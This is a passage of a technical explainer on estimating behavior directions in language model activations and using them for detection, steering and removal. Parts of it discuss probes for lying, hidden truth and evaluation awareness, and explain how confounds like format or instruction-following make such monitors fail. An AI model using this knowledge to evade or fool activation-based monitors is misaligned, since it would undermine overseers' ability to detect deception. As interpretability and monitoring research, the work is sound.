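# Choosing statistical estimators for behavior directions in language model activations

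## Activations, contrastive data and estimators

A behavior direction is a line in a language model's activation space that is associated with something the model does, such as refusing a request, deceiving a user or noticing that it is being tested. Researchers estimate these directions from examples. They can then detect a behavior by measuring how far along the line the model's activations lie. They can also change the behavior by adding the direction to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, or project the direction out of the activations, which is called removal. None of these methods requires retraining the model, which is much of the reason they interest people who work on AI safety.

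The choice of statistical estimator can considerably change the direction found. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) computed steering directions in several ways for one chat model, at one layer, using one set of examples about corrigibility (willingness to let developers correct or modify the system). Steering with a difference of averages gave the corrigible answer a mean probability of 85.7 percent on test questions, compared with 64.3 percent for a principal component of the same data.

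### Activations and contrastive pairs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. A stack of layers then updates each vector, adding information from earlier tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. An activation, written h, is the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta used in much of this literature, has 32 layers and d = 4,096 (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). With one vector per layer, that makes 131,072 numbers per token. Researchers usually pick one layer and one position and work with the 4,096 numbers there.

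The examples mostly come as contrastive pairs, two inputs meant to differ only in whether the behavior is present. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions. One corrigibility question is whether the model consents to using more slang and less formal language, as its developers would like. Option A consents and option B does not. Both members of the pair contain the whole question and both options, but the positive member ends with the letter A and the negative member with the letter B. The paired difference, D, is the positive member's activation at that letter minus the negative member's. The refusal pairs have the same form. For example, one has a question about hiding plagiarism from detection software, with one option that answers and one that declines. There were 290 questions for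 corrigibility and 408 for refusal.

Both members of a pair share every word up to the last letter, so subtracting their activations removes much of what the topic and phrasing contribute, but it leaves the effect of the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by whether they came from an "A" or a "B", whatever the behavior. The average of D is therefore free of the letter's effect only if the answer showing the behavior is "A" about as often as "B".

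Some datasets have no pairs. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts by whether the model naturally shows the behavior on them, then compared the two groups. They wanted activations from ordinary prompt tokens, which may be distributed differently from activations at an appended answer letter. But the two groups contain different questions, so differences in question content do not cancel automatically.

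### Why a direction at all

Averaging differences makes sense only if the behavior shifts activations in roughly the same way across inputs. The general form of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some features that way. The strong version is false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and a type of recurrent network stores token position in concentric shells. Counterexamples can't refute the weak version, because a defender can say that any given counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

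Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only when it names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. They illustrate this with a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers using its activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When researchers redefined the feature as "my piece or yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent.

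It is reasonable to assume that behaviors like refusal and sycophancy have an approximate direction. Braun points out that linear classifiers repeatedly find single vectors that predict such features, and that pushing activations along those vectors changes what the model does. But based on his own experiments on 36 behavior datasets, he also thinks steering becomes unreliable where a line approximates the behavior badly. We can't tell which case applies from the estimator alone. For example, subtracting the average "Sunday" activation from the average "Wednesday" activation gives a plausible-looking vector whether or not the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle.

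Lee and colleagues add that a feature can be readable from activations even if the model doesn't use it to produce its output. This is one reason detection and steering can require different directions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) is named after this problem.

### The target and the estimate

Five terms from linear algebra and statistics carry most of the load.

- The mean of a set of activations is their average, taken coordinate by coordinate.
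- Their covariance is a d × d matrix whose entries describe how each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.
- An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning; for a covariance matrix, the stretching factor (the eigenvalue) equals the variance along that direction.
- The projection of h onto a direction u of length 1 is the part of h that lies along u, with signed length uᵀh.
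- The cosine between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposed.

Now suppose contrastive pairs kept arriving from the same source forever. The average paired difference would settle on a fixed vector, the population target:

δ = E[h⁺ − h⁻] = E[D]

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations of the positive and negative members, and E denotes the average over the whole source. Nobody observes δ. With n pairs, one computes the sample version instead, and the hat marks it as an estimate:

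δ̂ = (D₁ + … + Dₙ) / n

It is easy to confuse δ with its estimate δ̂. Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector, in the sense that v = δ minimizes the expected squared distance between h⁻ + v and h⁺. This holds because the expected squared distance equals E‖D − δ‖² + ‖δ − v‖², and v affects only the second term. The theorem does not establish how close δ̂ is to δ with a few hundred pairs.

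*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions computed from two halves of a dataset split by topic. For one model, at the last token, the two mean differences had a cosine similarity of 0.86 for English text and 0.11 for Yoruba. The weights of a logistic regression classifier agreed less well, at 0.52 for English and −0.02 for Yoruba. Two directions with a cosine near zero cannot both be close to the same target, so at least one half of the Yoruba data gave a direction far from it.

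Besides sampling error, flaws in the contrastive pairs can also make δ̂ miss the behavior. If option A were the consenting answer in every corrigibility question, δ itself would mix consent with the letter A. A million more such pairs would bring δ̂ closer to δ, but bringing δ closer to the behavior would require better data.

### Four estimators and the information they need

The rest of the subject turns mainly on four estimators:

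- The mean difference is the average activation with the behavior minus the average without it.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) on paired differences returns the directions in which the vectors D are most spread out.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance Σ, the matrix describing how activations vary among examples with the same label.
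- Sliced inverse regression (SIR) groups examples by a score, rescales activations so that their covariance is the identity matrix (whitening), and returns the directions along which the group means differ most.

These methods need different things from the data, and this often narrows the choice before any question of accuracy comes up.

| What the investigator knows | Estimators available | What the data leave open |
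|---|---|---|
| A label for every example | Mean difference, LDA | How individual examples match up |
| Which member of each pair is positive | Mean difference, LDA, PCA on paired differences | Degrees of the behavior |
| The pairs, but not their order | PCA on paired differences | Which end of the line is the behavior |
| A graded score for every example | SIR | Little, if the score is good |
| Nothing | PCA on all activations together | Whether a component concerns the behavior at all |

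The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so shuffling the pairs does not change the mean difference δ̂, as Braun notes. The benefit of pairing comes from the design of the data. If the two members of a pair were independent draws and both classes had covariance Σ, the covariance of D would be 2Σ. Members that share a question vary together, and the shared variation cancels in D.

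Losing the order within pairs is more serious because the average of differences with arbitrary signs tends to zero, which rules out the mean difference. Their spread remains, because D and −D lie on the same line. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and influential source for this approach, uses between 5 and 128 unlabeled pairs, normalizes the differences, takes the first principal component, and then determines its sign. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) deliberately removes the order by multiplying every difference by a random +1 or −1 before running PCA.

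Random signs look like vandalism, but they have a use. Ordinary PCA begins by centering, that is, by subtracting the mean from the data. With random signs the mean is already zero in expectation, so centering removes almost nothing and PCA works on the full second moment:

E[DDᵀ] = Cov(D) + δδᵀ

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use the same identity for activations measured from a common center. The term δδᵀ lets PCA find the mean shift, and centering ordered differences removes that term. *HeadEdit* (2026) does this deliberately to keep variation between prompts and discard fixed differences such as tone and response format, but acknowledges that this may also remove a useful behavioral signal. Im and Li describe the extreme case in which every pair shifts by exactly the same vector. The mean difference would recover that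 vector perfectly, while centered PCA would have no variation to analyze.

"PCA on paired differences" can mean either of two procedures, centered or uncentered, which treat the mean in nearly opposite ways. Im and Li's argument is about centered PCA. If they also centered the differences in their experiments, the 21-point gap on corrigibility is a good reason to distrust centered PCA but a much weaker reason to distrust uncentered PCA.

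Neither the mean difference nor PCA on pairs can use graded scores, such as "7 out of 10 for evasiveness". SIR can, by dividing the range of scores into slices and comparing the average activation in each. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) notes that when the labels are already classes, the classes serve as the slices. PCA on the pooled activations is still possible without labels, pairs or scores, but the largest source of variation among the prompts may well be their topic. In Im and Li's illustration, the first component of the pooled activations is nearly orthogonal to the behavior direction.

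The estimators can also disagree with infinite data, because the population target of LDA is Σ⁻¹δ, not δ. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two point along the same line only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ. For example, if δ = (1, 1) and the coordinates are independent with variances 1 and 4, LDA shrinks the noisier coordinate and returns (1, 0.25). The cosine between this direction and δ is 0.86, which corresponds to an angle of 31 degrees.

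### Thousands of dimensions, hundreds of pairs

Braun used 250 pairs per direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is typical. The dimension ratio γ = d/n measures the imbalance. A running example with round numbers makes its effects easier to follow:

D = δ + noise, with d = 4,096, n = 200 pairs, noise variance 1 in every coordinate, and ‖δ‖² = 25

The noise here is in the difference D, not in a single activation, and is independent across coordinates and pairs. The dimension ratio is γ = 4,096/200 = 20.48. The signal strength ℓ, the squared mean shift divided by the noise variance per coordinate, is 25.

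The positive and negative members of a pair are easy to tell apart if the true direction is known. Along that direction, D averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is normally distributed, using the sign of the projection to tell them apart would give the wrong answer about once in 3.5 million pairs.

When the direction is unknown, the noise in all 4,096 coordinates matters. In one paired difference D, the noise has a squared length of about 4,096, so its length is about 64, while the signal δ has length 5. The cosine between D and δ is therefore about 0.08, which means they are nearly perpendicular. Averaging 200 pairs reduces the noise variance in each coordinate to 0.005, but the total over 4,096 coordinates is still 20.48, which equals γ and is close to the signal's squared length of 25.

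Covariances are even harder to estimate. A 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while the 200 paired differences contain only 819,200 numbers. LDA requires the inverse of such a matrix, but a sample covariance matrix computed from 400 activations has no inverse, because the activations vary in at most 398 directions once the two class means are subtracted. The matrix is therefore usually regularized, which stabilizes it before inversion. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which uses LDA to separate harmful from safe prompts, reports that omitting regularization lowered F1, a classification score, by up to 27 points when data were scarce.

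How well a direction separates the examples used to estimate it can be a misleading measure of its quality. With 400 activations in 4,096 dimensions, barring exact coincidences in the data, some direction separates the positive from the negative examples perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled at random.

The running example is unrealistic in that its noise is equal in all directions. Real activations also carry nuisance variation from topic, length, wording or format, and this variation is larger in some directions than in others. In one analysis in *HeadEdit*, a small set of components accounts for about 56 percent of the variation in paired differences that remains after subtracting their mean. Vogels and colleagues expect activations to vary less along the behavior direction than along others, so they adjust distances between activations for the spread in each direction.

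Equal noise is still the right place to start because all four methods then estimate the same line, so any disagreement between them is sampling error. Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives LDA the same target as the mean difference. The leading eigenvector of E[DDᵀ] also lies along δ, with eigenvalue 26 compared with 1 for every other direction, and so does the SIR direction with two groups. Later sections let the noise differ by direction, which makes the targets differ too.

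## Choosing between detection, steering and removal

When activations vary more in some directions than in others, the best direction for detecting a behavior is no longer the best one for steering or removing it. This is true even with unlimited data, so an investigator has to decide what the direction will be used for before choosing an estimator.

A two-coordinate example shows how far apart the directions can be. The class means differ by δ = (3, 1), and within each class the coordinates are independent with variances 100 and 1, so Σ = diag(100, 1). The first coordinate accounts for most of the difference between the means, but also for nearly all of the within-class variance.

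### Detection

A linear detector computes a score wᵀh from a weight vector w and flags activations whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose both classes are Gaussian (normally distributed) with the same covariance Σ. The best possible score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the two probability densities at h, because no other score catches more positives at the same rate of false alarms. Each log density contains the term −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), where μ is the class mean. The part that is quadratic in h is the same for both classes and cancels, which leaves

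log p₊(h) − log p₋(h) = δᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

The weight vector is therefore Σ⁻¹δ, the LDA direction. Its length doesn't matter, since we can rescale the threshold to match. Without the Gaussian assumption, projecting onto Σ⁻¹δ still maximizes the distance between the class means, measured in within-class standard deviations.

In the example, the LDA direction is Σ⁻¹δ = (0.03, 1), which gives the first coordinate almost no weight. It is about 70 degrees from δ (cosine 0.345). The class means are 0.33 standard deviations apart along δ and 1.04 apart along the LDA direction. For Gaussian classes of equal size, this gives 57 percent accuracy along δ and 70 percent along the LDA direction.

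Large weights in a linear detector don't reliably show where the behavior appears. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurement channels. The first contains a brain signal plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the second contains only the distractor. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so the second gets a weight of the same size despite containing no brain signal. Those weights are right for a brain-computer interface, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the mean difference between classes, which is zero in the second channel. Multiplying the LDA weights, Σ⁻¹δ, by the covariance matrix Σ recovers the mean difference δ.

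In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) study directions in language model activations that separate true statements from false ones. They prove that logistic regression also finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ, given infinite data from two Gaussian classes with equal covariance. But they apply the Σ⁻¹ correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and they score activations from other datasets with δ alone.

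Σ⁻¹δ is the right target for detection on data like the training data, but the case for it is much weaker for a monitor that will run on unfamiliar inputs, because Σ describes the noise in one particular dataset. If the second coordinate in the example has variance 100 on new data instead of 1, the separation along the old LDA direction falls to 0.11 standard deviations, while the separation along δ is 0.32. Marks and Tegmark found that the plain mean difference generalized about as well as logistic regression on the larger Llama 2 models, but worse on the smallest.

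In practice, logistic regression training may also end well before the direction reaches Σ⁻¹δ. Im and Li show that the first training step from zero weights points close to δ, and that later steps can move the direction away from δ. This may be why Braun found that separation along the mean difference correlated strongly with separation along the logistic regression direction, but not significantly with separation along the LDA direction.

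### Steering

Steering adds a fixed vector v to activations, so v's length and sign matter as well as the line it lies on. Im and Li judge v by the mean squared distance between each shifted negative and its positive partner. By this criterion the best choice is v = δ, the mean of the paired differences, and any other choice adds ‖δ − v‖² to the error. Measuring distance after whitening would give the same answer, since a mean minimizes squared error under any such rescaling, so the best v does not depend on Σ⁻¹.

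In the example, taking no step leaves an avoidable squared error of ‖δ‖² = 10. A step of length ‖δ‖ along the LDA direction leaves 10 + 10 − 2 × 10 × 0.345 = 13.1, which is worse than taking no step. Even the best step along that direction, of length 1.09, leaves 8.8.

This criterion concerns only where activations end up, and even there it can fail for individual inputs, as Im and Li acknowledge. If half the pairs shift by +10 along some line and the other half by −8, the mean difference is +1, and adding it leaves every negative activation 9 units from its positive partner.

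More importantly, the squared-error theorem leaves out the model's output. For a small step v, the average change in an output is approximately vᵀg, where g is the average gradient of that output with respect to the activations. The theorem does not relate g to δ: g depends on the layers after the intervention, while δ depends on the activations that reach those layers.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that recorded activations and outputs do not in general determine the effect of an intervention. They take a direction in which the recorded activations never vary and add to the output function a term that changes only in that direction. This leaves the recorded data unchanged, along with any mean differences or classifier weights computed from them, but the effect of a step in that direction can take any value, depending on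 the added term.

The construction in the theorem's proof doesn't apply to the mean difference, δ̂. Because δ̂ is a combination of differences between recorded activations, it has no component in the directions where the data never vary. The data may still not determine its effect. The construction does apply to many directions from other sources, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. When Guo and colleagues switched off single features, gradients predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97 percent of the cases that had an effect, while a linear regression predicted it in only 17 to 35 percent.

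A second argument for δ does involve how the model uses its activations. EleutherAI, an AI research group, assumes that the model reads the concept through some unknown linear score βᵀh, and that this score predicts the labels better than a constant would. Then βᵀδ is positive, so a step along δ always raises the score. For every other direction, there is some β that meets the same condition but for which a step in that direction lowers the score.

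The vector β = (1, −1) meets that condition in the two-coordinate example, because βᵀδ = 2. A step of length 1 along δ raises this score by 0.63, while the same step along the LDA direction lowers it by 0.97. If the model instead used β = (0, 1), the LDA step would raise the score by 1.00 and the δ step by only 0.32. So δ is the safe choice when β is unknown, but it may be far from the best one. The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, and it requires the model's readout to be linear.

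Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with the mean difference δ for steering. They estimated both directions from statements about the locations of cities, and both classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words about equally well. They shifted activations on the Spanish statements along each direction and measured how far the model's true-or-false answer moved. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true statements. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, logistic regression scored 0.13 and the mean difference 0.77. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.55 and 0.58, so the advantage of δ can nearly vanish on a different model.

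### Removal

Projecting out δ replaces h with h − (uᵀh)u, where u is δ rescaled to length 1. The class means differed by δ before the projection, so afterward they differ by δ − (uᵀδ)u, which is zero.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that when two classes have equal mean activations, no linear classifier b + wᵀh can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train logistic regression. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average prediction, and equal means make that average prediction the same for both classes. Conversely, a linear map gives this guarantee only if it sends δ, the difference in class means, to zero. Projecting out a single direction therefore works only if that direction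 is δ, although its sign and length don't matter.

Projecting out the LDA direction in the example leaves the class means 2.97 apart, or 0.30 standard deviations, and a linear classifier could still use this difference.

The LDA direction does have a role in removal if the aim is also to disturb the activations as little as possible. Orthogonal projection onto the space perpendicular to δ is one of many maps that equalize the means. The one that changes activations least, which gives *LEACE* its name (least-squares concept erasure), is for two classes

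h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

with μ now the overall mean. The formula measures the concept with the LDA score and then subtracts the corresponding multiple of δ. With two equally common classes and an overall mean of zero, orthogonal projection in the example moves activations by an average squared distance of 92.6, and the LEACE formula by 11.7. Most of the difference is noise in the first coordinate, which orthogonal projection deletes along with the concept. The two methods coincide when δ is an eigenvector of Σ. *MidSteer* (2026) proves this for the simplest case, in which the covariance is the identity matrix.

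The guarantee that no linear classifier can do better than a constant covers only convex losses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even when the classes have equal means, a linear score can still be informative under AUROC, the probability that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. Suppose that after removal every negative scores 0, while 90 percent of positives score 1 and the rest score −9. Both classes average zero, but the AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold of 0.5 would classify 95 percent of examples correctly if the classes were equally common.

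Nonlinear classifiers may also use differences in spread or shape that remain after the projection, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. Belrose and colleagues apply their method at every layer in turn to erase a concept from a whole network.

The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the means. In new data, projecting out the estimate δ̂ leaves the part of the mean difference δ that is perpendicular to δ̂. If the cosine between δ and δ̂ is 0.8, the remaining difference has 60 percent of the original length.

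### An early comparison of the three uses

In 2023, researchers tested directions for all three purposes on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the Utility dataset. Each of its pairs contains two short descriptions of a situation, one more pleasant than the other. The researchers obtained directions in seven ways:

- the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate"
- PCA on all activations
- PCA on paired differences
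- the line between two clusters found by k-means, an algorithm that groups data without labels
- the mean difference
- logistic regression on paired differences
- random choice

Logistic regression classified best, at about 83 percent. "Love" minus "Hate" reached about 78 percent without any training data, and random directions about 60 percent. (The researchers had flipped every direction to point toward the pleasanter sentence, which by itself lifts random directions above 50 percent.)

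In the steering test, the model continued 500 test sentences with each direction added and then with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier checked whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. Most of the directions worked, but logistic regression did significantly worse than the others in later layers.

The removal test was the most demanding. The researchers projected out each direction and trained a fresh linear classifier on what was left. The mean difference did about as well as LEACE, and PCA on paired differences also worked. Removing either the logistic regression direction or the "Love" minus "Hate" direction was indistinguishable from removing nothing.

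Those results fit the three targets well. The logistic regression direction had a low cosine with all the others, as one would expect if it had moved toward Σ⁻¹δ. "Love" minus "Hate" could be close enough to δ to classify and steer, even though removing it leaves much of the mean difference in place. Sampling error also had a visible effect. After the mean difference was removed, a new classifier performed at chance when trained on the data used to estimate the direction, but above chance when trained on a separate half. The results cover one concept in one model, now an old one, and sentiment is easy to steer, so they are more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a ranking of methods.

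### Detection without control

More recent work has found behaviors that are easy to detect, but the direction that detects them fails to control them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* mainly studies hallucination about things that don't exist. Gemma 2 2B answered 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a logistic regression tested on held-out questions separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000.

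The experimenters then built two detection directions. One was the mean difference between activations on fake and real questions. The other came from the model's output matrix, in which each row is the direction in activation space that promotes a particular token. They averaged the rows for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones. They built a control direction the same way from words that begin a refusal. Its cosine was 0.12 with the vocabulary-based detector and −0.06 with the mean difference. Two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.02.

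The steering results are more informative than the cosine similarities. Adding the mean difference made the model fabricate more, while the vocabulary-based detector lowered fabrication from about 70 to 40 percent.

The choice of contrast may explain why the mean difference backfired. The experimenters wanted to move the model from fabricating to declining, but they computed the difference from real entities to fake ones. Gemma fabricated answers to most of the fake questions, so the mean activation for those questions is mostly an average over cases where it fabricated. The squared-error theorem can hold exactly for this contrast without applying to refusals. Computing δ from fabricated to declined answers, using only fake questions, would test the mean difference more fairly.

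The experimenters also rotated the vocabulary-based detector 15 degrees toward the control direction. On held-out questions, steering with the rotated detector raised refusals from 40 to 73 percent for obviously fake entities and from 13 to 60 percent for subtler ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. But the baseline was no steering, so these results don't show that the rotation helped. In a smaller trial with 20 fake questions, the unrotated detector produced 85 percent refusals and the rotated one 90 percent, a difference of one question.

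A low cosine also does not predict that steering will fail. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models tested, yet one of them, Llama 3.2 1B, declined every fake question without any steering. For the paper's second behavior, whether the model wraps its output in code formatting, a vocabulary-based direction both detected the behavior and fully steered it, even though that direction was also nearly perpendicular to a detector built from activations.

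Steering with classifier directions also gave poor results in other experiments from 2026. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along hallucination detectors corrected none of the errors, across several architectures and model sizes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a logistic regression direction for how errors propagate through a model's written reasoning did no better than random directions over 11,556 generated answers. Steering with eight directions at once changed 14 of 57 examples (25 percent) in one category, while no single direction changed more than 5 percent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction to make answers more accurate, including classifier weights and the mean difference. None consistently helped, though the evaluations were small.

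The results of Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) in *Pretty Linear Liars* suggest that the way researchers fit a detector may partly explain failures like those in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, which their paper does not discuss. They trained linear regressions to predict people's birth years from 8,000 Llama 2 7B activations. They then replaced one person's component along the fitted direction with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match. With ordinary least squares, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, it was 7.1. A direction trained directly on the outcome of the intervention reached 6.4, and the ridge direction was within 26 degrees of it.

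Their mathematics connects the targets for detection and steering. Along each principal component of the activations, the regression weight is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, a component with tiny variance can get a huge weight from a trivial covariance. As λ grows, the weights approach the covariances themselves. For a two-class label, the covariance between activations and label is proportional to δ, so the fitted direction moves from Σ⁻¹δ at λ = 0 toward δ as λ increases. The best intervention on Llama came from a penalty in between, and stronger penalties made it worse.

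Part of the failure on Llama was sampling error, since the unpenalized regression also predicted poorly for new people. But Emneby and colleagues found the same failure in a small transformer where the unpenalized regression predicted held-out data about ten times more accurately than ridge regression did. So a direction that predicts well on new data may still fail to steer. A missing penalty also can't explain everything in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, because the direction that backfired there was already the mean difference.

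## Building the labeled data

The mean difference between invented and real entities was meant to make Gemma decline, but it made the model fabricate more. Another estimator could have had the same problem, because all estimators take the labels as given. If the labels correlate with wording, topic or format as well as the behavior, the population target is wrong.

### Labels that follow something else

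Suppose every activation is a sum,

h = m + y·b + z·t + noise

where m is a fixed baseline, b is the shift due to the behavior, and y is 1 when the behavior is present and 0 otherwise. Likewise, t is the shift due to a nuisance property, such as multiple-choice format, and z is 1 when the prompt has that property. Averaging each class and subtracting gives

δ = b + (p₊ − p₋)·t

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of positive and negative examples with the property. The number of examples doesn't appear in this formula, so collecting more of them can't remove t.

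Let b have length 5, like δ in the running example, and let t have length 10 and be perpendicular to b. If every positive example is multiple-choice and no negative example is, the cosine between δ and b is 0.45. If 90 percent of the positive examples and 50 percent of the negative examples are multiple-choice, it is 0.78. Xenos and colleagues introduced this kind of imbalance in topic, and it cut one mean-based method's steering score nearly in half.

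LDA can correct much of the error in the 90/50 case because format varies within each class and so contributes to Σ. With a noise variance of 1 per coordinate, LDA shrinks the format part of the direction from 4 to 0.22 and leaves the behavior part at 5. But if format and label coincide exactly, format doesn't vary within either class, and LDA also returns b + t.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this exact coincidence "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally prompts, the true bit always equals the answer the game requires, so fitting a classifier to either label is the same computation. Jayabahu fitted a truth classifier on ally prompts alone, using a Gemma 2 9B that had learned the game through reinforcement learning. The classifier's AUROC on rival prompts was 0.006,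 and a reader could easily mistake this almost perfectly reversed ranking for a model hiding the truth. A classifier fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations. It also had about twice as many examples, but extra ally prompts could not have separated the two labels.

Format causes a similar problem in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B activations to separate standard test questions from casual user requests of similar length. She then rewrote user requests as test questions. She also trained a second classifier on all four combinations of purpose and format. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each classifier labeled "evaluation".

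| Training data | Standard test questions | Casual test prompts | Casual user requests | User requests in test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and casual requests only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four combinations | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first row is strong evidence that the usual contrast measures format. The second row is weaker evidence that crossing the two properties isolates evaluation, because the casual test prompts are opening lines from a dialogue dataset and the classifier may only be detecting that dataset. Neither classifier labeled any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as evaluation.

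A lie detector can end up measuring whether a model followed instructions instead of whether it told the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier detectors on Llama 3.3 70B with questions where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one followed it. Seven scored below chance. The researchers then added a third topic to an existing training set, along with questions where the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) required the false answer. Training on the extended set raised the AUROC on the obedience test from 0.105 to 1.000. On statements made in the role of a flat-earther, an astrologer and similar characters, the AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976.

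These repairs cover only the confounds that someone has thought of. On another model, one of the earlier detectors passed all three of the paper's confound tests and still scored 0.171 on the role-play statements. Detectors of harmful requests have a similar weakness. *False Sense of Security* (2025) traces their accuracy largely to instruction phrasing and trigger words. The detectors in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign prompts that only sounded harmful.

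### What pairing cancels

True pairs remove confounds that both members share. Write the members of pair i as

hᵢ⁺ = cᵢ + b + eᵢ⁺  and  hᵢ⁻ = cᵢ + eᵢ⁻

where cᵢ is the contribution of the shared content and the e terms are noise. Then

Dᵢ = b + eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻

and the content is gone, however unusual the mix of topics. The cancellation is exact only if content and behavior add. If the behavior shifts activations differently on different topics, the average of D still depends on which topics the data contain.

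With two unmatched sets of prompts, each activation has its own content, and the target becomes

δ = b + E[c⁺] − E[c⁻]

which equals b only if the two sets have the same average content. Researchers can still match the examples arbitrarily, first with first and second with second, to get differences for PCA. Like any shuffling of pairs, this leaves the mean difference unchanged, so a topic bias in δ stays exactly as large as it was. Arbitrary matching does affect the spread of the differences. In general,

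Cov(D) = Σ₊ + Σ₋ − C − Cᵀ

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the two classes and C is the covariance between the members of a pair. For true pairs, C contains the content variance and subtracts it twice, once for each class. For arbitrary pairs from independent sets, C is zero and the differences have the summed covariance of both classes.

Suppose that in the running example each activation has noise variance 0.5 per coordinate, so that D has variance 1 as before, and that topic adds variance 20 along one direction perpendicular to δ. With true pairs, the largest eigenvalue of E[DDᵀ] is still 26, along δ. With arbitrary pairs, the topic direction has eigenvalue 41, so PCA returns it as the first component. For the mean difference, topic adds only 40/200 = 0.2 to an expected squared error of 20.48. Real topics vary along many directions, and each adds to this error, but unmatched data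 with balanced content are still a much bigger risk for PCA on differences than for the mean.

*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) uses both designs in one benchmark of 17 concepts. For seven, including hedging and causation, the negatives are rewritten versions of the positive passages. For the other ten, the negatives come from different sources than the positives. The six concepts that every method detected with an AUROC above 0.90 all have negatives from different sources, while the five that stayed near chance all have rewritten ones. This is a reason to trust high scores less when the negatives come from different sources, though it doesn't prove that the sources made those six concepts easy to detect, since the rewritten concepts may simply be subtler.

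Balancing a property across pairs also controls for it less completely than holding it fixed. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) randomized which answer expressed the behavior ("A" or "B", "Yes" or "No"). Steering still worked better toward one answer than the other, and the favored answer differed between datasets. Randomizing removed the answer's average effect from the direction, but the model still responded differently depending on the answer.

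Pairing can't cancel the effect of the text that creates the contrast. If every positive prompt begins with the same announcement of a test, the difference is D = b + w + noise, where w is the effect of that particular wording. Since w is the same in every pair, averaging over more tasks doesn't remove it.

### One concept in 36 framings

Noël measured how much the wording matters for evaluation awareness in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026). Noël wrote six texts that present a prompt as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, then paired each evaluation text with each ordinary-use text to get 36 framing pairs. One evaluation text describes a trial that an oversight team is monitoring. The ordinary-use texts include a private chat, a production service and an agent partway through a job. The task text was byte-for-byte identical in every framing. Noël computed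 mean differences for ten open-weight models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

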